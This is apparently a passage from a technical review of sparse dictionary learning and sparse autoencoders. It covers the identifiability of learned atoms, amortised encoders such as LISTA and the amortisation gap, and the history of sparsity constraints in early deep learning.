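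A one-way implication is a milder case. Suppose an atom for "labrador" is active only when an atom for "dog" is, while "dog" also occurs without it. The sets that contain "dog" can then isolate its line, but every set that contains "labrador" also contains "dog". Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the remaining freedom as

a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ = (a₁ + λa₂)d₁ + a₂(d₂ − λd₁)

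where d₁ is the parent, d₂ the child and λ any positive number. The two sides are equal, use two atoms each and have non-negative coefficients. The child's direction is therefore ambiguous, but both atoms are active for exactly the same data points as before. A negative λ would sometimes make the parent's coefficient negative, provided that the child is sometimes much stronger than the parent.

Peng and colleagues proved that, for families of one parent and two mutually exclusive children, large enough dictionaries identify when the parent and children are active. Dorrell's condition gives the opposite result for the L1 objective, where separate atoms for parent and child are never a local optimum. Whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is too, so the rescaled value of "labrador" is then always −1. Separate atoms could therefore be a local optimum only if the cosine were 1.

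The results differ because the methods optimize different objectives. With orthogonal atoms and coefficients of 3 for the parent and 2 for the child, the true code has an L1 norm of 5. Merging the parent into the child's atom gives coefficients of 1 and 2.83, which lowers the L1 norm to 3.83. Both codes use two atoms, so merging has no advantage under a method that fixes the number of active atoms, as Peng and colleagues assume. Feature absorption under an L1 penalty is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks the more general concept.

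### Too many atoms or too few

Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem still applies when the learned dictionary is slightly larger than the true one. If the learned dictionary has q atoms and the true one has p, the theorem guarantees that the learned dictionary contains at least p − (r − 1)(q − p) of the true atoms, as long as q(r − 1) < pr. In the grid example, r is 2, so a learned dictionary of 18 atoms must contain at least 14 of the 16 true ones. With two or more active atoms per point, the theorem guarantees nothing once the learned dictionary is twice the size of the true one.

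An L1 penalty makes oversized dictionaries more problematic, because representing a data point with one atom in its direction always gives a smaller L1 norm than combining several atoms in other directions. Dorrell shows that with no limit on the number of atoms, one optimal solution gives every data point its own atom. Fewer atoms are enough when points lie on the same ray from the offset or close to the offset. A larger L1 dictionary can therefore keep splitting concepts without getting closer to the true atoms.

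Peng and colleagues also studied learned dictionaries that are too small to hold every true atom. They assume that every data point uses exactly K atoms and that the presence of one atom never guarantees the presence of another. They also assume that the learned dictionary allows K active atoms per data point and that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. For a learned dictionary of q atoms, their theorem guarantees recovery of every true atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the q most common. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows as √q, which is about 362 for 131,072 learned atoms. Their simulations recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

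The experiments applied sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 atoms to two large models' embeddings of 90 million texts. Two atoms matched if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7 (an angle of up to about 46 degrees). About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-atom dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Between dictionaries trained on different texts, 26% to 59% of atoms matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. Some concepts, such as words beginning with "a", disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and returned in larger ones. This did not happen when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active atoms as the largest.

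These results fit the theory and are evidence that the atoms aren't arbitrary products of training. They don't show that the embeddings are sparse sums of true atoms, because training could also find the same directions in every run if similar texts form dense clusters.

### Spurious minima in sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder must learn an encoder as well as a dictionary, so its training can get stuck in more ways. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and two hidden units, only the stronger of which may be active at a time. The first unit responds to both features with strength 1 and has the atom (½, ½), while the second never responds. The squared errors for the two features add up to 1, although a separate unit for each feature would reduce them to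 zero. Changing only the decoder can't lower the error, and changing only the encoder can't either unless it changes which units respond.

Tang and colleagues call such points partial minima. They proved that an approximate loss is convex in the encoder and in the decoder separately, as long as each unit keeps responding to the same features. They also proved that if the features can be divided among the units so that at least one unit responds to several, any such division has a partial minimum with positive error. These results explain how units with mixed meanings can persist, but not how often training ends at partial minima. Training changes the encoder and decoder together, so it may escape some of them.

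The approximation also requires extreme sparsity, because it treats features as if they occurred one at a time. Its error bound is informative only when the average number of active features is well below one. The main synthetic experiment was outside that range, with 1,000 features each active 1% of the time, or an average of ten per data point. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients recovered 84.9% of the features with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Those with an L1 penalty recovered none, and their average best cosine similarity was 0.205. Tying some units to known features raised recovery of the remaining features from 84.9% to 87.6% in the better design.

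### Agreement between training runs

The true atoms are unknown for real activations, but separate training runs should at least agree. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that agreement on the dictionary isn't enough. For some dictionaries, two encoders can use different atoms from the same dictionary and still reconstruct the data equally well, much as the point (1, 1) in the plane had three exact two-atom codes.

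Their positive theorem compares two autoencoders with low error on essentially all the data. It assumes that the sets of atoms the codes use together nearly preserve lengths, a version of the restricted isometry property that ignores unused combinations. It also assumes that these sets overlap in enough different ways, including pairs that share just one atom, and that the coefficients vary enough within each set. The two dictionaries and their codes then nearly agree, up to order and sign, and the difference vanishes as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

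Nelson and colleagues tested this with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions. They compared a standard autoencoder, one that allows negative coefficients, and a version that adds a penalty for distorting lengths and an encoder that refines its code in five steps. Code overlap is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Data | Autoencoder | Squared error | Code overlap | Mean cosine of matched atoms |
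|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random atoms | Standard | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.606 |
| | Negative coefficients allowed | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.935 |
| | Five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-160M activations | Standard | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| | Negative coefficients allowed | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| | Five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

On synthetic data, the five-step encoder nearly eliminated the error, and its runs agreed almost perfectly. On the language model's activations, it again had the lowest error, but its runs agreed the least. Nelson and colleagues attribute this disagreement to optimisation, meaning that the training runs stop at different solutions. But the error of 0.148 is far above the near-zero level at which the theorem guarantees close agreement, and it could mean that sums of 40 atoms do not fully describe these activations. The experiment cannot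 separate the two explanations because there is no true dictionary to compare against.

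## Encoders that predict sparse codes in one pass

A recognition system needs sparse codes for many overlapping patches of every image. One system from 2008 computed them at 128 × 128 positions, so each small picture required 16,384 separate optimisations. For each patch, 100 steps of ISTA (iterative soft thresholding) take about 200 times as many multiplications as multiplying the patch by a single matrix. An encoder is a function trained to predict the code with roughly the computation of that single matrix multiplication. Using one is called amortised inference, because the computation used in training is spread over all later inputs.

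### Tying the encoder to the optimal code

Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues (2006), in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, trained an encoder matrix W and a dictionary D together. Each patch x has a code z, and a nonlinear function turns z into a sparse version z̄ before reconstruction. Training lowers the energy

E = ½‖z − Wx‖² + ½‖x − Dz̄‖²

The first term measures how far the code is from the encoder's prediction, and the second is the reconstruction error. The nonlinear function compares each unit's value with a running average over earlier patches and gives a large output only when the current value is unusually high, so each unit is active for few patches.

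For each patch, the algorithm takes three steps:

1. Compute Wx as a first guess at z.
2. Improve z by gradient descent on E.
3. Keep z fixed and change W and D slightly to lower E.

An ordinary autoencoder would skip step 2 and always use Wx as the code. Ranzato and colleagues found that this failed, because their nonlinearity is flat almost everywhere and passes hardly any gradient back to the encoder. With step 2 included, the search soon needed only four iterations per patch on average. The method learned 200 edge-like atoms from 100,000 patches in under half an hour, and the rows of W were nearly identical to the atoms, apart from scale. After training, step 1 alone gives the code.

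*A Unified Energy-Based Framework for Unsupervised Learning* (Ranzato, Boureau and colleagues, 2007) places this model in a general framework in which learning means giving training points low energy and all other points higher energy. An overcomplete autoencoder with no restriction on its code could give every point low energy by copying any input, but a sparse code prevents this.

Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, then added a prediction term to the usual sparse coding objective. Their method, predictive sparse decomposition, minimises

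‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁ + α‖a − F(x)‖²

where F(x) = G tanh(Wx + c) is the encoder, with a bias vector c and one adjustable gain per unit in the diagonal matrix G. The weight α determines how closely the code must follow the encoder. At α = 0 the encoder has no influence on the dictionary, and the method is close to Olshausen and Field's. As α grows without limit, the code must equal F(x), and the model becomes a sparse autoencoder. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used α = 1. They reported that the autoencoder limit worked well when there were about as many atoms as dimensions, but that a finite α gave better features when the code was highly overcomplete.

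The encoder was more than 100 times faster than an exact algorithm, but its codes were not very accurate. On 20,000 patches, their signal-to-noise ratio relative to the exact codes was 3.1 decibels, so the error had about half the power of the exact codes. An encoder trained separately to copy the exact codes scored about the same, at 3.2 decibels. At matched sparsity, though, the predicted codes gave slightly better recognition accuracy than the exact ones on Caltech 101, a set of photographs of objects. The signs of the predicted codes also changed less often between consecutive video frames than those of the exact codes.

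The review *Representation Learning* (2012) suggests that this is because exact codes can change abruptly when the input changes slightly, while the prediction term favours codes that a smooth function can compute. A classifier may benefit from that stability even when some of the atoms are wrong, but the errors matter more to someone who wants to interpret the atoms as causes.

### Unrolling ISTA into layers

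In *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (2010), Gregor and LeCun identified two faults in this encoder. The tanh function is steepest at zero, so the encoder rarely outputs values near zero. Its units also cannot suppress one another, so if two filters are similar and an edge matches one of them, both respond, whereas sparse inference would use only the better match.

ISTA does include competition, which is easier to see after rearranging its update:

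a ← S_θ(Wx + Va)

with W = Dᵀ/L, V = I − DᵀD/L and θ = λ/L. Here S_θ is soft thresholding, and the off-diagonal entries of V make overlapping atoms inhibit each other. Starting from zero, the first steps are

a⁽⁰⁾ = S_θ(Wx)

a⁽¹⁾ = S_θ(Wx + Va⁽⁰⁾)

a⁽²⁾ = S_θ(Wx + Va⁽¹⁾)

Each iteration of ISTA has the form of a neural network layer. Gregor and LeCun used a fixed number of layers and learned W, V and θ, which all layers share, instead of calculating them from the dictionary. They called the result LISTA, for learned ISTA. They trained it on patches paired with their optimal codes, which a conventional algorithm computed in advance with a fixed dictionary. Gradient descent reduces the squared difference between the network's output and the optimal code.

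The table gives that squared difference for patches of 10 × 10 pixels.

| Method | 100 atoms | 400 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| One pass with tanh | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| One pass with soft thresholding | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| One LISTA iteration | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| Three LISTA iterations | 0.98 | 2.12 |
| Seven LISTA iterations | 0.52 | 1.62 |
| One FISTA iteration | 21 | 22 |

One LISTA iteration (the first thresholding plus one round of inhibition) was as accurate as 18 iterations of FISTA, the accelerated form of ISTA, with 100 atoms and 35 iterations with 400 atoms. These counts somewhat overstate LISTA's advantage because its iterations can take more computation. With 400 atoms, V has 160,000 entries, while FISTA can work with the 40,000 entries of D. But Gregor and LeCun could remove about 80% of the connections in V with only a modest loss of accuracy.

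LISTA can be this fast because it only has to work for inputs like its training data. As Moreau and Bruna (2016) point out, ISTA and FISTA are generic methods that do not exploit the distribution of the inputs. However, LISTA is not guaranteed to reach the optimal code if it runs for more steps than it was trained for.

Gregor and LeCun also unrolled coordinate descent, which updates one coefficient at a time, and tested its codes on handwritten digits. The classification error was 1.66% with one pass, 1.42% with ten learned steps and 1.33% with exact inference, which took about 18 times as long as the ten steps. They considered differences below 0.1 percentage points insignificant, so exact inference did not measurably improve classification over ten learned steps.

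### The encoder of a sparse autoencoder

If coefficients cannot be negative, soft thresholding becomes max(b − θ, 0). This is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, applied to b − θ. The first layer of LISTA is then

a = ReLU(Wx − θ)

A standard sparse autoencoder computes ReLU(Wx + c), which is the same function with c = −θ. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes it as a one-layer LISTA with non-negative codes and a different training objective. LISTA is trained to reproduce optimal codes for a fixed dictionary. Autoencoder training uses no optimal codes and instead adjusts W, c and D together to lower the lasso objective for the encoder's own codes, so the dictionary adapts to the codes the encoder can produce.

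*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) extended this correspondence to other nonlinearities by deriving different encoders from different penalties. Each encoder takes one gradient step on the reconstruction error from a code of zero, then applies the penalty exactly, as ISTA does with the L1 norm.

| Nonlinearity | Effect on each value | Corresponding penalty or limit |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with threshold λ | Subtracts λ, then removes negatives | L1 penalty, no negative coefficients |
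| JumpReLU | Removes values below √(2λ), leaves the rest unchanged | L0 penalty, no negative coefficients |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest values | At most k active, no negative coefficients |
| AbsTopK | Keeps the k largest absolute values | At most k active, either sign |

The methods in the first three rows are in common use, and all exclude negative coefficients. Zhu and colleagues proposed the fourth, AbsTopK, so that a single atom could represent opposite concepts. For example, one atom had a positive coefficient for "man" and a negative one for "woman". In tests on four language models, AbsTopK outperformed TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders overall.

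The correspondence explains where the nonlinearities come from, but the resulting codes aren't necessarily good solutions. Thresholding solves the problem in one step only when the atoms are orthonormal. The derivation also uses a step size of 1, which is too large to guarantee progress when the dictionary is overcomplete. For the point (1, 1) and the three atoms in the plane, with λ = 0.1, one step gives the code (0.9, 0.9, 1.3), whose reconstruction, (1.68, 1.94), overshoots the point. Learned weights can correct the scale, but they can't correct every error.

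### What one pass can and cannot compute

In that example, the code with the smallest L1 norm, (0.25, 0, 1.25), uses d₁ but not d₂. An encoder with tied weights (its rows are the atoms) and a common threshold cannot produce this code, because d₁ and d₂ have the same inner product with the point. A separate threshold of 1 for d₂ would set its coefficient to zero here, but also at (0, 1), where d₂ is the only atom needed.

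Untied weights repair part of the problem. For points with no negative coordinates, the L1 solution has these coefficients:

a₁ = max(0, x₁ − 0.75x₂)

a₂ = max(0, x₂ − 1.33x₁)

a₃ = the smaller of 1.25x₂ and 1.67x₁

The first two are ReLU units with weights (1, −0.75) and (−1.33, 1), so an untied encoder computes them exactly. It cannot compute the third. The third unit must output zero at every multiple of (1, 0) and of (0, 1), because d₁ or d₂ alone represents those points. This requires both weights and the bias to be zero or negative, so the unit also outputs zero at (1, 1), where its coefficient should be 1.25.

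One round of inhibition fixes this. The third coefficient also equals 1.25x₂ − 1.25a₂, so a second layer can compute it from the input and the first layer's value for a₂. With suitable weights, LISTA with one iteration therefore gives the exact L1 solution for all these points. ISTA, whose weights are fixed by the dictionary, took 51 steps just to set the coefficient of d₂ to zero at (1, 1) with λ = 0.1.

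### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the loss in code quality from using a fixed encoder instead of solving the inference problem for each data point. One way to measure it is by the objective:

gap = average of [objective at the encoder's code − lowest objective over all codes]

According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive and well trained enough to return an optimal code for every activation. Even when the gap is small, the encoder can choose the wrong atoms. At (1, 1) with λ = 0.1, the first ISTA step gives the code (0.45, 0.45, 0.65), with an objective of 0.168. The optimum is 0.144, so the gap is only 0.024, but the code uses d₂, which is absent from the optimal code. Experiments with known causes therefore often compare the codes directly.

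*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved that a one-layer encoder has a nonzero amortisation gap when the data are built from p atoms in m dimensions, with m < p, and up to k atoms are active, with k at least 2. The proof assumes that the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, so sparse inference could recover the codes.

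For non-negative codes and no biases, the proof is by contradiction. Before the nonlinearity, the encoder's values are WDa, a linear function of the true code a. If the encoder recovers the codes exactly, unit i must output aᵢ whether atom i is active alone or together with atom j, so atom j must contribute nothing to unit i. This holds for every pair, so WD is the identity matrix, which has rank p. But WD passes through only m dimensions, so its rank is at most m, which is less than p.

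The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code, which is more than most uses require. For example, suppose five atoms are active with coefficients of 1, and no two atoms have a cosine above 0.05 in absolute value. With tied weights, the pre-activations are between 0.8 and 1.2 for active atoms and at most 0.25 for inactive ones. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 therefore selects the right atoms and estimates their coefficients to within 0.2. However, interference from strong coefficients could hide a weak one of 0.2. O'Neill and colleagues contrast their worst-case result with earlier proofs that one-layer encoders succeed on most codes from certain random distributions. Their argument also does not apply to encoders with several layers, such as LISTA.

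### Experiments on the gap

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions and three active at a time. Their score was the average absolute correlation between true and predicted coefficients, after matching the atoms. When they trained encoders on the true codes, one with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the autoencoder on the codes and about 10% higher on the atoms. The gap between encoders was slightly larger in a test with 1,000 atoms in 200 dimensions, again with true codes for training.

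The true coefficients came from a normal distribution, so about half were negative. A ReLU encoder cannot output negative values, but sparse coding can, which may explain part of its advantage. The comparison between the two kinds of encoder avoids this problem because both end in the same nonlinearity.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on activations of GPT-2 small. A language model described 500 atoms per method, and a second instance of the model used each description to predict which texts activated the atom. The median score was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the one-layer encoder and the locally competitive algorithm, which ran 100 inference steps per batch. If the amortisation gap made atoms hard to interpret, the iterative method should have scored higher than the one-layer encoder, but O'Neill and colleagues suspect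 they trained it poorly. The larger encoder's high score refutes the idea that only simple encoders find describable atoms, but it does not show that GPT-2 uses those atoms in its computation.

A more direct test keeps a trained autoencoder's dictionary and replaces only its encoder. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used orthogonal matching pursuit as the replacement on activations of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B, and measured how well the models predicted text from the reconstructions. Orthogonal matching pursuit recovered most of the predictive performance lost with the encoder, but on one graphics processor it handled about 13,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, compared with 1.8 million for the encoder.

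Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, made the same replacement with FISTA on artificial data, and it hardly improved recovery of the true coefficients. FISTA was nearly perfect when given the true dictionary, so the problem was the learned atoms, many of which pointed in substantially wrong directions. The two results are compatible because a search can reconstruct an activation more accurately by finding a better combination of the available atoms, but it cannot recover the true causes if those atoms are wrong.

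The encoder may still be partly responsible for the wrong atoms, because it trains together with the dictionary. With 100 true atoms in 47 dimensions, dictionary learning that used FISTA throughout scored about 0.98 on recovery after 1,000 samples, and the autoencoders did not match that score even with more data. But with 5,000 true atoms, learning with FISTA also failed, with scores similar to the autoencoders'.

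The differences were small on real activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on codes for Gemma-2-2B activations from eight text datasets, using dictionaries of 16,384 atoms. Average accuracy was 95.8% with FISTA, 94.6% with a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% with the raw activations. They expect a fixed encoder to do worst on new combinations of concepts, but this test did not withhold any combinations from training.

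## Sparsity constraints in early deep learning

Between 2006 and about 2012, many researchers trained neural networks on unlabelled data to obtain features for classifiers. A feature here is a number computed from the input, such as how strongly an image patch matches an edge at a given angle. In the lecture notes *Sparse autoencoder*, Ng (2011) motivates this work by pointing out that hundreds or perhaps thousands of researchers had spent years designing features by hand for vision, audio and text, and that this approach did not scale well to new problems.

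One obstacle to learning features from labelled examples was that many tasks had few labels. LeCun (2008), in *Deep Learning*, reported that a purely supervised convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across an image) classified only 20% of Caltech 101 photographs correctly after training on 30 images per class.

Deep networks were also hard to train from random weights. Training passes an error signal backwards through the layers and multiplies it at each unit by the slope of the unit's activation function. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then a common choice, has a slope of at most 0.25. Five such layers multiply the signal by at most 0.001 unless large weights compensate, so the first layers hardly learn.

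In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues got around the difficulty of training deep networks by training one layer at a time. The first layer learns to model unlabelled data, its outputs become the data for the next layer, and labels are used only at the end. Each layer therefore needs an objective that does not depend on labels, such as reconstructing the input from a sparse code.

### Three constraints on hidden units

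An L1 penalty on the activations works as it does in sparse coding and predictive sparse decomposition. It exerts a constant pull towards zero, even on units that are already almost never active.

Ng's notes instead set a target for each unit's average activation over the training set. If the average for unit j is ρ̂ⱼ and the target is ρ, the penalty is

Σⱼ [ρ log(ρ/ρ̂ⱼ) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂ⱼ))]

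Each term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, one with probability ρ of being active and the other with probability ρ̂ⱼ. The table gives the penalty for one unit at Ng's suggested target of 0.05, along with its slope, which determines how strongly training pushes the unit's average activation toward the target.

| Average activation | Penalty | Slope |
|---|---|---|
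| 0.01 | 0.041 | −4.0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.094 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 1.8 |

Unlike the L1 penalty, this one pushes a rarely active unit back up, about four times as hard as it pushes down a unit with an average activation of 0.2. The full cost also includes the reconstruction error and a penalty on large weights. Without the weight penalty, units could meet the target with tiny activations and large output weights to compensate. A network with 100 hidden units, trained on whitened image patches of 10 × 10 pixels, again learned edge detectors.

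Makhzani and Frey dropped the sparsity penalty in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). Their network, an early TopK autoencoder with tied weights, reconstructs the input from only the k largest hidden activations. Training updates only the weights of the selected units. This selection is the network's only nonlinearity, and it fixes the number of active units at k.

### Rarely active units and sparse codes

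A unit that is active for few inputs is not the same thing as an input that activates few units. Take a network of 100 units that are either on or off:

| Pattern of activity | How often each unit is active | Active units per input |
|---|---|---|
| Each input activates 5 units, and all units get equal use | 5% of inputs | 5 |
| All units are active together on 5% of inputs | 5% of inputs | 100 or 0 |
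| The same 5 units are active on every input | 100% for five units, never for the rest | 5 |

The Kullback–Leibler penalty with a target of 0.05 is zero for the first two patterns. The all-or-nothing pattern carries so little information that the reconstruction error makes it unlikely, but the penalty does not guarantee a sparse code for any particular input. Makhzani and Frey call the property that the penalty controls "lifetime sparsity".

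Keeping the five largest activations rules out the all-or-nothing pattern but still allows the same five units to be selected for every input. Makhzani and Frey saw something similar when they trained with k = 15 from the start. The algorithm assigned a few units to groups of training images, much as k-means does with its centres, and the other units were never selected and so never learned. To avoid this, they started with k = 100 and lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

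They also proved that the selection finds the right atoms if coefficients are positive and

kμ ≤ (smallest active coefficient) / (2 × largest)

where μ is the coherence. At the lowest possible coherence for 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, the condition covers 12 active atoms of equal strength, or 6 if the weakest is half as strong as the strongest. Makhzani and Frey go on to argue that a network with low reconstruction error must have learned a sufficiently incoherent dictionary. That doesn't follow, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

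Their experiments measured classification error. On handwritten digits, with 1,000 hidden units and a simple classifier trained on the features, it was 1.35% for k = 25, 1.54% for k = 40 and 2.10% for k = 10. The best competing autoencoder, which used random noise instead of sparsity, reached 1.60%, and raw pixels gave 7.20%. At k = 10 the atoms were too global to divide a digit into parts such as strokes.

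The best result came from training with 25 active units and then giving the classifier the 75 largest activations. A classifier can therefore perform better with a denser code than the one used to learn the dictionary.

### Self-taught learning

Suppose someone wants to tell elephants from rhinos and has only a few labelled photographs. Transfer learning would need labelled photographs of other animals, and the usual semi-supervised methods would need more photographs of elephants and rhinos. Raina, Battle and colleagues (2007), in *Self-taught Learning*, asked whether random images from the internet could help, even if none of them showed either animal. Their method has three steps:

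1. Learn a dictionary from the unlabelled data by sparse coding.
2. Keep the dictionary fixed and infer a sparse code for each labelled example.
3. Train an ordinary classifier on the codes.

Raina and colleagues worked from the idea that edges and other common patterns are useful for describing almost any photograph, and they applied the same procedure to audio and text. A slide summary of the work, *Self-taught Learning*, reports improvements of roughly 8% to 21% on web pages and news articles, and of 1% to 7% in another group of tests. The codes also beat standard kernels, the similarity functions that many classifiers used at the time, by about 6% to 13%.

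The gains depend on how well the sparse coding model fits the data. Its squared error corresponds to Gaussian noise, which poorly describes word counts that are mostly zero. According to a later and broader treatment, also titled *Self-taught learning*, the algorithms work best with millions of parameters and large amounts of unlabelled data.

### Corners and junctions in a second layer

Sparse coding and independent component analysis had repeatedly produced edges, but object recognition needs more than a single layer of edges. In *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007) studied what a second layer would learn and compared the results with cells in V2, the cortical area that follows V1.

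Each layer was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a probabilistic model in which binary hidden units connect to the inputs but not to one another. Training makes the observed data more probable under the model. On their own, such models tend to learn dense codes, so Lee and colleagues added the penalty

λ · Σⱼ (p − average activation of unit j)²

with p = 0.02 in the first layer and 0.05 in the second. Makhzani and Frey later described this penalty as a Kullback–Leibler term, but the 2007 version is a squared difference. It too controls how often a unit is active, and not how many units an input activates.

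The first layer learned 400 atoms, the familiar oriented edges, from 100,000 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. The 200 units of the second layer combined these edges into longer contours, corners and junctions. Lee and colleagues then tested the network on pairs of lines meeting at different angles, the same stimuli that Minami Ito and Hidehiko Komatsu had used on macaques. The table gives the share of units or cells whose preferred angle was between 60 and 120 degrees.

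| | Preferred angle near 90 degrees |
|---|---|
| Cells in macaque V2 | 22% |
| Network with the sparsity penalty | 17% |
| Network without it | 2% |

As the last row shows, with careful tuning and long training, the network without the sparsity penalty sometimes learned edges in its first layer, but its second layer still contained few corners. Sparsity in the first layer therefore affected what the next layer could learn. The match is weaker as evidence about the brain. Lee and colleagues said that it by no means shows that the cortex is a network of this kind, and thought it might instead reflect how common contours and corners are in natural images.

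### The face and cat detectors

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) suspected that earlier networks had learned only edges and blobs because they were too small. They trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million frames of 200 × 200 pixels, each from a different YouTube video, using 1,000 machines for three days. The work became widely known for its "cat neuron", which responded strongly to images of cat faces.

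The network repeats one stage three times. Each stage applies linear filters to small regions of its input, pools neighbouring filter outputs and normalises the local contrast. With filter outputs Wx, its objective is

‖x − DWx‖² + λ · Σⱼ √(ε + Σᵢ Hⱼᵢ(Wx)ᵢ²)

where the fixed weights H define the pools and ε is a small constant. Within a pool the penalty measures ordinary length, and across pools it adds the lengths up like an L1 norm. If two filters respond with 3 and 4, they cost 5 in the same pool and 7 in different ones (ignoring ε and taking the weights as 1). The penalty therefore favours few active pools, each made of filters that tend to respond together. An edge and a slightly shifted copy of it can share a pool, which makes the pool's output less sensitive to position.

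Le and colleagues looked for a face detector by testing every unit on 37,000 images, 13,026 of which showed faces. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds and recorded the highest accuracy.

| Detector | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit before training | 67.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% |
| Best of 100,000 image patches used as filters | 74.0% |
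| Best unit after training | 81.7% |
| Best unit after training without face images | 72.5% |

Choosing the best unit and threshold on the test images inflates the accuracy, but the same procedure raised the untrained network's accuracy by only about two points. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when the training set contained no detectable faces, which is good evidence that the unit had learned from faces. The best units for cat faces and human bodies reached about 75% and 77%. Le and colleagues also computed the input that activated the best face unit most strongly, and it looked like a face.

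Even so, the face unit misclassified about 6,800 of the 37,000 images, so it was more selective than reliable. Le and colleagues also retrained the network without contrast normalisation, which lowered the accuracy to 78.5%, but they reported no such test for the sparsity penalty, so its role remains unclear.

They then used labels to fine-tune the whole network to sort ImageNet photographs into about 22,000 categories. It reached 15.8% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier result. The same network trained from random weights, without unsupervised learning, reached 13.6%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from the size and design of the network and from supervised training.

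### How much the dictionary matters

In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, Coates and Ng (2011) tested whether sparse coding succeeded in classification because of its dictionary or its codes. They learned dictionaries with one method and computed codes with another, trying nearly all combinations.

The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each dictionary had 1,600 atoms for patches of 6 × 6 pixels. Coates and Ng computed codes both by full sparse inference and with a one-layer ReLU encoder that had tied weights, a fixed threshold and a second set of outputs for negative matches. A linear classifier received the codes, averaged over each quarter of the image. The table gives cross-validation accuracy.

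| Source of the dictionary | Its usual encoder | Sparse inference | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 70.5% | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| Randomly chosen patches | 76.0% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.8% | 76.5% | 76.7% |
| Matching pursuit with one atom | 71.4% | 78.7% | 78.9% |
| Sparse coding | 77.9% | 78.5% | 78.5% |

Sparse coding clearly performed best when each method used its usual encoder. But the dictionary from one-atom matching pursuit, a method close to k-means, gained more than seven points when sparse inference replaced its usual encoder, and then did as well as the sparse coding dictionary. On the test set, a dictionary of random patches, which requires no learning, reached 79.1% with a fixed-threshold encoder, compared with 78.8% when sparse coding was used for both the dictionary and the encoder.

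Coates and Ng concluded that the atoms only have to cover the space of inputs roughly, so that some atom lies near any input. They expected learning to matter more for small dictionaries. For anyone who wants to interpret atoms, the result means that high accuracy is weak evidence that a dictionary is the true one.

Sparse inference kept an advantage when labels were scarce. On Caltech 101, with 30 labelled images per class, it reached 72.6% accuracy whether its atoms were learned or randomly sampled from the data. The fixed threshold reached 67.7% with learned atoms. Adjusting the threshold so that every input had exactly 20 nonzero coefficients raised this to 70.1%, an early sign that fixing the number of active units per input could help. On CIFAR-10, the advantage of sparse inference disappeared as the number of labels grew.

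### Supervised training takes over

Sparse codes had helped most when labelled data were scarce, so larger labelled data sets reduced their advantage. Rectified linear units (ReLUs) made deep networks much easier to train. The slope of a ReLU is 1 whenever the unit is active, so the error signal passes through it at full strength, whereas a sigmoid cuts the signal to a quarter or less. ReLUs also output exact zeros without any sparsity penalty.

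In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a deep convolutional network with ReLU units on more than a million labelled ImageNet photographs, without unsupervised pretraining, and won that year's ImageNet competition. The correct label was missing from the network's top five predictions for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Its first layer learned oriented edges, as sparse coding had, but as a by-product of classification. Unsupervised pretraining later returned with language models, which learn by predicting text and don't need a sparse code.

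Researchers later used the k-sparse autoencoder beyond its original purpose, first on word embeddings and then on language models. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) uses it to study a model's internal representations. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for kinds of text on which one language model does better than another. Its autoencoder pools the activations from a batch of inputs and keeps the largest, an average of 50 out of 3,000 per input, so some inputs can use more units than others.

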